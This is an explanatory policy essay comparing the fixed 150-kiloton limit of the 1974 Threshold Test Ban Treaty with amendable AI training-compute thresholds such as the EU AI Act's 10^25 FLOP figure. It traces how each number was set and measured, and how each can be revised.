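# Fixed treaty numbers and amendable thresholds for AI training compute

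## What the two kinds of limit are

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapons tests with an explosive force above 150 kilotons. Neither Washington nor Moscow has changed the figure since, and the United States remains a party to the treaty, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, also contains a numerical limit. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) dates the political agreement on the Act to 8 December 2023. The Act singles out AI models that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train, and it requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend that number when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

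A number that only a new treaty or statute can change gives everyone something stable to plan around and is hard to weaken quietly, but it may go out of date because AI training methods change from year to year. An agency that can revise the number can keep it current, provided that the agency acts and does not end up serving the companies it regulates.

### Kilotons and operations

A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of the explosive TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons and the Nagasaki bomb about 21, according to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a memoir of the 1974 talks by the deputy head of the US delegation. The treaty therefore allows tests ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It looks strict only when compared with the largest earlier explosions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the American Castle Bravo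 test of 1954 at 15,000 kilotons and the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961 at roughly 50,000.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers as it processes a large body of data. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled.

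*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. A thousand such chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 at that speed, and longer in practice, because chips in real training runs fall well short of it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the law journal article's estimate that 10^26 is about five times GPT-4's total. Although the exponents look close, 10^26 is ten times 10^25, the same ratio as the treaty limit to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

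Neither nuclear yield nor training compute is simple to measure. Ifft recalls that even the testers could not predict or measure yields precisely. With compute, the difficulty is more in deciding which operations count. Under the AI Act, the total includes fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. A regulator could therefore raise or lower the effective threshold by changing the counting rule, without changing the published number.

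A deeper difference is that kilotons measure the energy a weapon releases, while operations measure the computation used to train a model. A 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy in any decade, but the capability achievable with 10^25 operations rises as algorithms improve.

Governments use compute as a stand-in for capability because the two have tended to rise together. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and the expense of large runs keeps small firms and universities below the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros, which only a handful of companies were then paying.

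Compute is a rough stand-in for risk. Under Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but compute misses some dangers altogether. The law journal article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. Specialised models like this can need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

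### Caps and triggers

A cap is a number above which an activity is banned. A trigger is a number above which the activity stays lawful but brings extra legal duties. Both are called thresholds.

The 150-kiloton figure is a cap. In Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), each party undertakes "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any larger underground weapon test. The AI figures now in law are triggers for obligations. European rules allow a company to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, but require it to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes a similar trigger in a state law of September 2025, which places obligations on developers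 of models above 10^26 operations.

Several proposals would cap AI training compute. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban developing AI systems above an agreed compute limit. *Taking control* (2023) suggested starting such a ban at 10^24 FLOP, with a lower threshold above which development would be lawful but regulated. An example in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a limit of 10^27 FLOP and a register of training runs above 10^25. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22.

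These caps differ by a factor of a thousand. By contrast, the American side in 1974 was moving toward a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, by Ifft's account. The AI proposals vary so widely because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues concede this and set their cap low for that reason. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is three times their cap but below the European threshold.

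The distinction matters for any comparison with the treaty because the number in a trigger can be cruder than the number in a cap. If a trigger is set too low, some harmless models go through evaluations they did not need, and the regulator finds out that they are harmless. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on roughly this ground, describing the number as an "initial filter" that selects models for a closer look, after which finer tests settle which precautions the developer must take. Setting a trigger too high is worse, since the regulator may never hear of a model it should have examined. A cap has no second stage, so it blocks useful work outright if it is set too low and leaves the dangerous activity lawful if it is set too high.

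The two limits also bind different parties. The 150-kiloton limit restrained the same two governments that could have raised it, and neither could have gained permission for bigger tests without granting it to its rival. A company under the AI Act has no vote on the threshold, but it loses nothing when the threshold rises, so it has a strong reason to lobby for an increase. The treaty's half-century of stability is therefore evidence about a cap between two rivals, and it applies only partly to a trigger that a regulator sets for an industry.

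### Fixed numbers and amendable thresholds

A fixed number is written into a treaty or statute and changes only when the parties amend the treaty or the legislature amends the statute. A named body, called the updater, may change an amendable threshold without such an amendment.

The treaty's 150-kiloton limit is fixed only in the sense that neither party can change it unilaterally and remain in the treaty. The treaty runs for renewable five-year periods, and the parties may consult on amendments before each one ends. Either party may also decline to renew, or withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

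The European threshold of 10^25 is amendable. The European Commission can change it through a delegated act, an EU legal act that changes non-essential parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. An amendable threshold can also stay the same, even when the law around it changes. Parliament and Council revised the AI Act itself in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, but the Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

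Legislators can also let a smaller body than the Commission update a threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations that would have applied only until the start of 2027. From then on, a new state office called the Frontier Model Division would have set the number.

The legal instrument that contains a threshold can matter more than any amendment clause. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, a reporting requirement that applied at 10^26 operations. Nobody revised the number before President Trump revoked the whole order on taking office.

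At least two of the proposed AI caps differ from the 1974 treaty's limit in that a designated body could update them. *Taking control* assigns updates to a new international body. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty's 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for writing a specific number into an agreement, but they would let a technical body change theirs.

### Five questions for any threshold

How a threshold behaves depends less on whether it is labelled "fixed" or "amendable" than on who may change the number, who can block the change, how fast it can be made, in which direction, and by what criterion. Two amendable thresholds can therefore behave quite differently. Scher and colleagues specify most of these details in their draft, so it is a convenient example.

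A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General updates their thresholds. Where inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may change a compute threshold immediately, and the change holds for thirty days. After that it needs the approval of an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The 1974 treaty has no comparable fast procedure, and an amendment takes as long as two governments take to agree. That may be tolerable for a physical quantity like explosive yield. But Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a two-year procedure would produce a threshold suited to training runs a sixteenth of the current size.

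The criterion for revising a limit is often the vaguest part. The treaty has none, and the AI Act's "state of the art" can be read in at least two ways. The threshold should rise as the most advanced models grow if the aim is to single out those models. But if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of capability, it should fall, because better algorithms reach that level with less compute.

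A threshold may therefore need to rise or fall, and Heim and Koessler list reasons for both. Raising it could make sense if falling costs bring smaller developers above it, or if evidence shows that the models it covers pose little risk. Rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower it. The European Commission can move its figure either way. The parties to the 1974 treaty committed themselves to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground weapon tests, so the only change they envisaged was a lower limit. SB 1047 would have indirectly limited the effect of lowering its threshold, because it would have covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and that condition was to stay in the statute after 2027. However far the Frontier Model Division cut the number of operations, the bill would not have reached a capable model that cost less than that to train.

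The power to block a change tends to protect whichever number is already in place. Either party can block an amendment to the test ban treaty, and in the EU either Parliament or Council can stop a delegated act. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every member of the Executive Council has a veto, and the old threshold returns if the council has not agreed to a change by the thirtieth day. The United States or China could therefore undo an emergency tightening of the cap by withholding consent.

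## How the 150-kiloton limit was set and why it never changed

### Filling in the blank

The American and Soviet delegations drafted the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in about five weeks in the early summer of 1974 and left the limit blank. Neither government had settled on a figure internally, and President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, would have to choose one at their summit at the end of June.

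The Soviet weapons ministry and the Ministry of Defence wanted a graded quota: one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of about 500 kilotons, and so on down. The Americans would not discuss it. Soviet diplomats also disliked it, because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow was ready to accept and because they did not want to defend a test limit that allowed a megaton. Near the end of the talks, Ifft recalls, Ambassador Walter Stoessel asked each member of the American delegation to recommend a limit. The diplomats and arms controllers recommended lower limits than the Defense Department's people did.

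Officials in Washington had been arguing about the level since March. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt compared three possible limits for Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The limits were given in seismic magnitude, which measures the strength of the ground motion that distant instruments pick up. A limit of magnitude 4.0 would allow explosions of 2 to 20 kilotons, depending on the rock, 4.5 would allow 5 to 50, and 5.75 would allow about 140 in hard rock. They thought the highest limit would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties also committed themselves to lowering it over time, as Japan had proposed. Yet they advised Kissinger to name either no figure or the high one while the agencies worked towards a consensus. The final limit of 150 kilotons was almost the same as the one they had ridiculed, and it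 came without a schedule of reductions.

The agencies that made and used the weapons pushed the number up. Ernest Graves, an Army general then at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built American warheads, remembers a first proposal of 50 kilotons. The weapons laboratories told him that a 50-kiloton limit would get in the way of better designs. Designers needed tests to make warheads lighter, and halving a warhead's weight saves money on the whole missile. Graves credits this lobbying with tripling the figure. In June 1974, the Department of Defense and the AEC asked for a limit of magnitude 5.8, plus five larger tests a year for a limited period (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). By Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's conversion, 5.8 is a little above 140 kilotons in hard rock, close to the final limit of 150. Nixon set a floor of 100 kilotons and opposed the Soviet quota in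 instructions that Kissinger sent to the agencies as *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974).

Accounts of the last step disagree even on whether the number went up or down. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon opened at 100 in Moscow. Kissinger learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer before the Soviets had replied.

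William Hyland, a Kissinger aide who attended the summit, gave a different account to Roland Timerbaev, who had been on the Soviet delegation, at an American embassy reception in 1984. Hyland said that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger objected and agreed on 200 with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, but later decided that 200 was still a bit too high and had Nixon propose 150. The Soviet leaders conferred in another room and came back to accept. When Gromyko protested that the Americans had already agreed to 200, Premier Alexei Kosygin told him to sit down and listen, a detail Timerbaev got from the interpreter.

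The American minutes, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, fit parts of both versions. Kissinger tells the leaders that the US side has proposed 150 kilotons and a single threshold. Brezhnev accepts and calls it "a big concession on our part", which suggests that Moscow had wanted a higher limit. But nobody in the printed minutes mentions 200, and Gromyko speaks about the figure only to add the word "kilotons" when Brezhnev leaves it out. The June papers are also hard to reconcile with Hyland's 600, unless the military meant that figure for the five larger tests a year. The documents support van der Vink and Paine's version somewhat better, though none of them rules out an earlier understanding on 200.

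Van der Vink and Paine think 150 kilotons was attractive because it barely restricted the American weapons programme and removed a Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could use Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where analysts believed it had conducted underground tests of up to about 3,000 kilotons. Nobody seems to have based the number on a judgement about which tests were dangerous, and Van der Vink and Paine point out that seismic stations abroad could have monitored 75 or 100 kilotons just as readily.

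The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing, and by then each side had collected much of the data that the limit would have prevented it from collecting. The delay gave the parties time to negotiate a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, but Graves had also insisted on 18 months to finish high-yield tests, and Nixon ordered a programme to complete all essential testing above 100 kilotons by January 1976. The United States used the interval to test prototypes with two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later told Congress that these tests had produced enough data to certify warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles, and that Washington normally assumed the Soviets had done the same. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976.

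### From a pledge to a treaty in force

The treaty's terms make it easier to keep the figure than to change it. Article V, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), renews the treaty automatically every five years unless one party gives notice at least six months before the term ends, so the limit stays in place if neither government acts. Article V contains no procedure for adopting an amendment and gives no third body a role. The only replacement it provides for is an agreement to end all underground weapon tests. At the summit, Brezhnev had suggested a target of four or five years for such an agreement, but Kissinger refused to accept any date.

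For sixteen years these terms had no legal force, because neither side had ratified the treaty. A second set of minutes, also titled *Memorandum of Conversation* and published by the Office of the Historian, records Kissinger warning Gromyko that the Senate would not approve it while a country could still pass off a large weapons test as a peaceful explosion for digging a canal. The two governments signed the companion treaty on peaceful explosions in May 1976. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, records that each government separately promised to observe the 150-kiloton limit pending ratification. President Carter then withdrew both treaties from the Senate to pursue a complete ban. Presidents Reagan and Bush opposed any further limits and wanted better verification before ratifying.

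For about twelve years, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to the limit without exchanging the test-site data that their negotiators had thought essential for checking it. In the fourteen years between the limit's effective date and ratification, the United States carried out about 220 nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. International law bound them loosely, since a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but either country could have ended that obligation by making clear that it would not ratify.

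In 1986 Reagan proposed to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that the two sides first fix verification and then negotiate further limits. Their teams in Geneva rewrote the treaty's protocol, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. The new protocol added thresholds below the 150-kiloton cap. When a country plans a test above 35 kilotons, the other may send inspectors, and above 50 kilotons it may measure the shock wave directly from a hole drilled beside the bomb. A country could avoid these checks by keeping its tests small, so the drafters added a rule for the first five years. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in a year, the other could still measure two of that year's largest tests. The drafters thus created new thresholds, including one that varied with a country's testing programme, but kept the cap at 150 kilotons.

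The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. By then testing was almost over. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, so the Soviet Union never tested while the treaty was in force. Gorbachev declared a moratorium in October 1991, which Boris Yeltsin continued for Russia. The US Congress imposed one in 1992, and President Clinton extended it.

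The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would in effect lower the limit to zero, but it has never entered into force, so the 1974 limit still binds the United States and Russia in underground tests. By the treaty's schedule, the 1974 treaty's current term runs from 11 December 2025 to December 2030. The limit could matter again, because Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive ban in 2023 and President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright then said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. If either country did resume explosive tests, the 1974 treaty would still allow yields of up to 150 kilotons.

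### Attempts to lower it

During the 1980s most of the organised pressure was to lower the limit. The treaty had not stopped either country from developing new warheads, and *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes new proposals for tighter limits reaching Congress every year. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold money for American tests above 1 kiloton, provided the Soviet Union reciprocated and accepted monitoring stations on its soil. House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision. The House passed it again in May 1987, while senators of both parties introduced a version that allowed a small quota of tests up to 15 kilotons.

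Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine made the most careful case for a lower limit in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (1987). They proposed limiting tests to 1 kiloton, except for about one test a year of between 5 and 15 kilotons, and based both numbers on weapon physics. In a modern strategic warhead, a fission explosion, the primary, compresses and heats the fuel of a much larger secondary. Designers raise the primary's yield with a few grams of deuterium and tritium gas, which must reach roughly 100 million degrees before it fuses quickly enough to help. They estimated that a practical primary reaches that temperature only after releasing about 0.4 kilotons. At around 10 kilotons, the primary becomes hot enough to radiate much of its energy as X-rays, which ignite the secondary. A strict 1-kiloton limit would therefore prevent countries from developing new types of weapon with yields above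 a few kilotons.

The yearly exception answered the objection that ageing warheads might stop working. Almost all known reliability problems concerned the primary, so a test of about 10 kilotons was large enough to investigate them. Between 1970 and 1985, the United States justified only eight tests by the need to correct defects in stockpiled weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues guessed that a similar number were done to find out how serious such defects were. Together, these came to about one reliability test a year, out of roughly 20 tests a year in all. A laboratory could not easily use the exception for weapons development, because even a modest improvement to an existing warhead took about ten tests to certify. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary and Livermore director, supported a similar scheme.

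They admitted that the limit would still let laboratories explore exotic weapons below a kiloton, and that disputes over compliance would follow unless monitors could measure small explosions accurately. Neither weakness seems to have decided the matter. For more than twenty years, opponents of a complete ban had argued mainly that nobody could verify one. By 1987, experts broadly agreed that 25 to 30 seismic stations in each country could identify even muffled explosions down to a few kilotons, and opponents began to argue more that testing itself was necessary. Paul Robinson of the Los Alamos laboratory had told Congress that the United States needed tests to develop warheads that could dig into the ground or disable mobile targets with microwaves.

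A more precise threshold could not settle that disagreement, because it was about purpose. Von Hippel and colleagues wanted to stop new weapon designs, while the laboratories wanted to keep making them. The Reagan administration rejected a complete ban for the foreseeable future, and Bush told the Senate in 1990 that the 150-kiloton limit had to be in operation for some unspecified period before anyone considered another. Within two years both countries had stopped testing, and most of the interest in an intermediate limit had gone.

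### A changing way to measure the same limit

The number 150 stayed put, but Washington changed its mind about which explosions had exceeded it. An observer thousands of kilometres away records only ground motion and has to work back to the energy of the explosion. Van der Vink and Paine give the formula in this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that American seismologists estimated from tests of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock between the explosion and the instruments. The Earth's upper mantle is unusually hot under Nevada and weakens seismic waves much more than the mantle under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a higher measured magnitude in Kazakhstan. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, a constant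 error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by a constant factor.

The overestimate can be large. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion, Longshot, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. At the same ratio, the formula would give about 560 kilotons for a lawful 150-kiloton test.

Washington had known about this problem since the mid-1960s but had not settled how large a correction to make. In the years after 1976, people leaked accusations of Soviet cheating to newspaper columnists, and government scientists could not refute them because the uncertainty range of each estimate extended above and below 150 kilotons. British seismologists made a larger allowance for the geology and got lower yields. Ifft writes that the dispute lasted for years before the American side accepted that the British estimates were more accurate. The treaty's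 original protocol would have helped, since it required each side to give the other the true yields of some past tests for calibration. But the exchange depended on ratification and did not take place until June 1988.

Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best correction, a few Soviet tests were still estimated at above 150 kilotons, but all of these estimates were within the scatter that measurement error would produce if every test had been legal. A revised correction could therefore make a test that had looked like a violation look lawful under the same limit.

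The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had first wanted to set the limit in seismic magnitude, which would have avoided converting magnitude to yield. But the permitted yield would then have depended on the rock, varying by as much as a factor of ten in Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's examples. The negotiators instead limited yield, the quantity they cared about, and accepted that there would be arguments over how to measure it. They also reached an understanding that one or two slight accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. A fixed limit in any field can be adjusted in the same way if officials can revise how the quantity is measured.

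### Why the figure lasted

The limit never changed partly because neither government could amend the treaty alone. But either could have left, and until December 1990 it would not even have needed to give formal notice under Article V. They probably stayed because leaving would also have freed the other side from the limit. An American withdrawal would have let the Soviet Union use Novaya Zemlya again, while the United States had no comparable site at home that it could use without public protest. A veto over amendments protects a fixed number when each party would lose something if its rival were free of the limit.

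Weak demand for larger tests also explains a good deal of why the limit never changed. Both countries had largely finished developing their biggest warheads by the early 1970s, and they tested more high-yield designs before the limit took effect. Later, more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large explosions. Designers also became better at predicting from a smaller test how a big weapon would behave, so a country could learn more under the same limit.

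Some still wanted larger tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports critics' objections that the limit froze a Soviet lead in high-yield warheads and left the United States with weapons poorly suited to hardened targets. Both sides also tested up to the limit. In 1976 the White House decided to test at design yields up to 150 kilotons, as Scowcroft told the agencies in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. American tests from 1980 to 1984 clustered at 5 to 15 kilotons and again at higher yields, and von Hippel and colleagues attribute the second cluster to the treaty. Seismologists who recalculated the yields of the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 found them almost identical, all close to 150 kilotons. The limit did constrain testing, but both sides found it acceptable. A fixed number can last for decades without restraining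 the regulated parties much if it leaves them most of what they need, so how long it lasts is poor evidence of how much it restrains them.

Political deadlock kept the limit from being lowered. The Carter administration regarded the treaty as a distraction from a complete test ban, and feared that opponents would attach crippling conditions in the Senate, where a third of the members plus one can block any treaty. The Reagan administration worried that prompt ratification would invite demands for tighter limits. Neither had much reason to propose 100 kilotons, or 50. The 1974 promise to keep negotiating produced no reductions, so negotiators who expect to tighten a fixed number later would do better to write the reductions into the original agreement.

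The end of testing is enough to explain why the limit has not changed since the moratoria of the early 1990s. A country that holds no explosive tests has no use for a higher limit and gains little from a lower one. The treaty therefore offers less evidence about fixed numbers than its age suggests. The limit is more than fifty years old, but it constrained active testing programmes only from 1976 to 1992, and for most of that time only through unratified pledges. AI companies are still training larger models, so a fixed compute threshold would face every year the kind of pressure that the test limit faced only while testing continued.

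## How the law lets regulators change a compute threshold

Changing the 150-kiloton limit would take a new agreement between Washington and Moscow. The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold on its own unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments votes the change down within a few months. In the United States and South Korea, lawmakers and presidents have tried giving this power to others, including a cabinet secretary and a state agency. California and New York have left changes to their legislatures.

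### The European procedure

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model falls into that class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to establish before training has finished, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

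In the European Commission's published text of Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. "Shall" makes this a duty, but the article sets no deadline, and the Commission judges when a change is necessary. In its guidelines for AI companies, the European Commission (2025) describes the provision more loosely, calling itself "empowered" to adjust the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that the Commission may choose when to act if a law doesn't specify timing. A member government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to persuade the Court of Justice that a change was necessary, not merely sensible.

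The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change. Recital 111 describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" and says the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks of what models can do. It also says the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules, should consult scientists, industry and civil society. Neither text specifies whether the threshold should rise or fall. After the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how cheaply a strong model could be trained, the law firm Pinsent Masons saw a case for raising the threshold, which would suit the EU's drive to simplify its digital rules, and a case for lowering it, because developers now need less compute.

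The definition of high-impact capabilities somewhat favors a higher threshold. The European Commission reads the definition as a moving standard and expects the qualifying level to change as capabilities increase.

The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps for changing the threshold. The Commission first consults experts chosen by each member state, but they do not vote. It also normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. Once it adopts the delegated act containing the new figure, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months. If both say early that they will not object, the new figure can take effect sooner.

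The EU's founding treaties make it hard to object to a new threshold. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, regardless of how many vote, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which France and Germany cannot reach alone. Both institutions can only accept the Commission's figure or keep the old one, which gives the Commission considerable control over the outcome. A full objection period lasts six months, which is short for lawmaking, but the compute used in the largest training runs would double in that time at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimate.

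Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. A revocation takes effect the day after it is published in the EU's official journal, or on a later date set in the decision, and does not affect delegated acts already in force. The threshold would then stay at its latest value unless a new EU law changed it. Without a revocation, the power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use by about the start of November 2028, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. The test ban treaty also renews every five years if nobody acts, but its renewal preserves a fixed number rather than a power to change one.

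### What the 2026 amendments left alone

Parliament and the Council could have set a new figure themselves when they revised the AI Act in 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postpones the rules for high-risk systems and adds new prohibitions. It amends no article between 50 and 56, so Article 51 still sets the figure at 10^25. It changes Article 97 only to cover two new delegated powers on unrelated subjects.

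Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on its plans for the threshold, which France and Germany wanted raised, and that it preferred not to tie the change to wider simplification. According to LexisNexis, an internal note of February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April. When the AI Office gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026, the threshold was still the one negotiators had chosen in 2023.

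### Moving the line while the number stays

The European Commission can change which AI models seem to exceed a compute threshold without changing the threshold itself, much as seismologists changed which explosions seemed to break a fixed limit when they revised their correction for Soviet geology. Its main tool is its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before those obligations began to apply. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they describe how the AI Office intends to read the law, and the Commission can amend or withdraw them without asking Parliament or the Council.

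The guidelines offer developers two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, according to the European Commission. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

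The other method starts from the model's size and works for most large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to correct the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

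The list of what counts as training compute matters more than the formulas for calculating it. As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments or generating synthetic data that anyone can download. It can also leave out auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a system's answers during training.

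The most important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger parent model. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a company spends 4 × 10^25 operations on a parent and then 6 × 10^24 on a distilled model, including the compute used to generate its private training data. Only the 6 × 10^24 counts, so the distilled model falls below the threshold. If the Commission included the parent's compute, the total would be 4.6 × 10^25. The Commission has warned that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so it could bring such models above the threshold without amending Article 51.

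Another interpretive choice puts more models over the threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run, even after release, as part of the same model's life. Later training therefore adds to the total, and a model that started below 10^25 can cross it while already on sale. The same choice can also delay the law's effect, because the Commission accepts in its FAQ that a release under a new name may legally be an old model. If the original was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its developer may have until August 2027 to comply.

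The guidelines also allow estimates to be wrong by up to 30 percent. A developer whose honest estimate is 9.9 × 10^24 could have used nearly 1.3 × 10^25 and still have followed them. The 1974 negotiators similarly allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. The margin matters little for the largest training runs, which exceed the threshold many times over, but it makes the threshold less exact for models close to it.

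A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could use up to 10^25 more without exceeding that limit. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 instead. Raising the Article 51 threshold would therefore also raise this fallback limit.

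The clearest example of the freedom that guidelines give the Commission is a lower threshold, not found in the Act, for whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 consultation paper proposed 10^22 FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and the final version uses 10^23. The Commission made this tenfold change within months, with no objection period. It explains that the reference models trained with less than 10^23 came from academic and non-profit groups, and it thought these models unrepresentative of those the law was meant to cover. The figure is only indicative, and there can be exceptions on either side of it.

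The Act itself provides two exceptions to the 10^25 line. The Commission may designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, considering factors such as its training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

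The Commission does not appear to have used this power, which it has had since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no designated model, and the panel of 60 experts who could issue an alert had only recently held its first meeting. Designation would let the Commission reach a small but dangerous general-purpose model without lowering the threshold for everyone. But someone must first notice the model, and the Commission must designate each one individually.

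A developer can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold is among the most advanced. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 or learning that it will, and it may make its case in the same notification. The developer bears the burden of proof. The Commission will look at benchmark results and at how far the model exceeds the threshold, but it will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees with the developer, they end when it gives notice of its decision.

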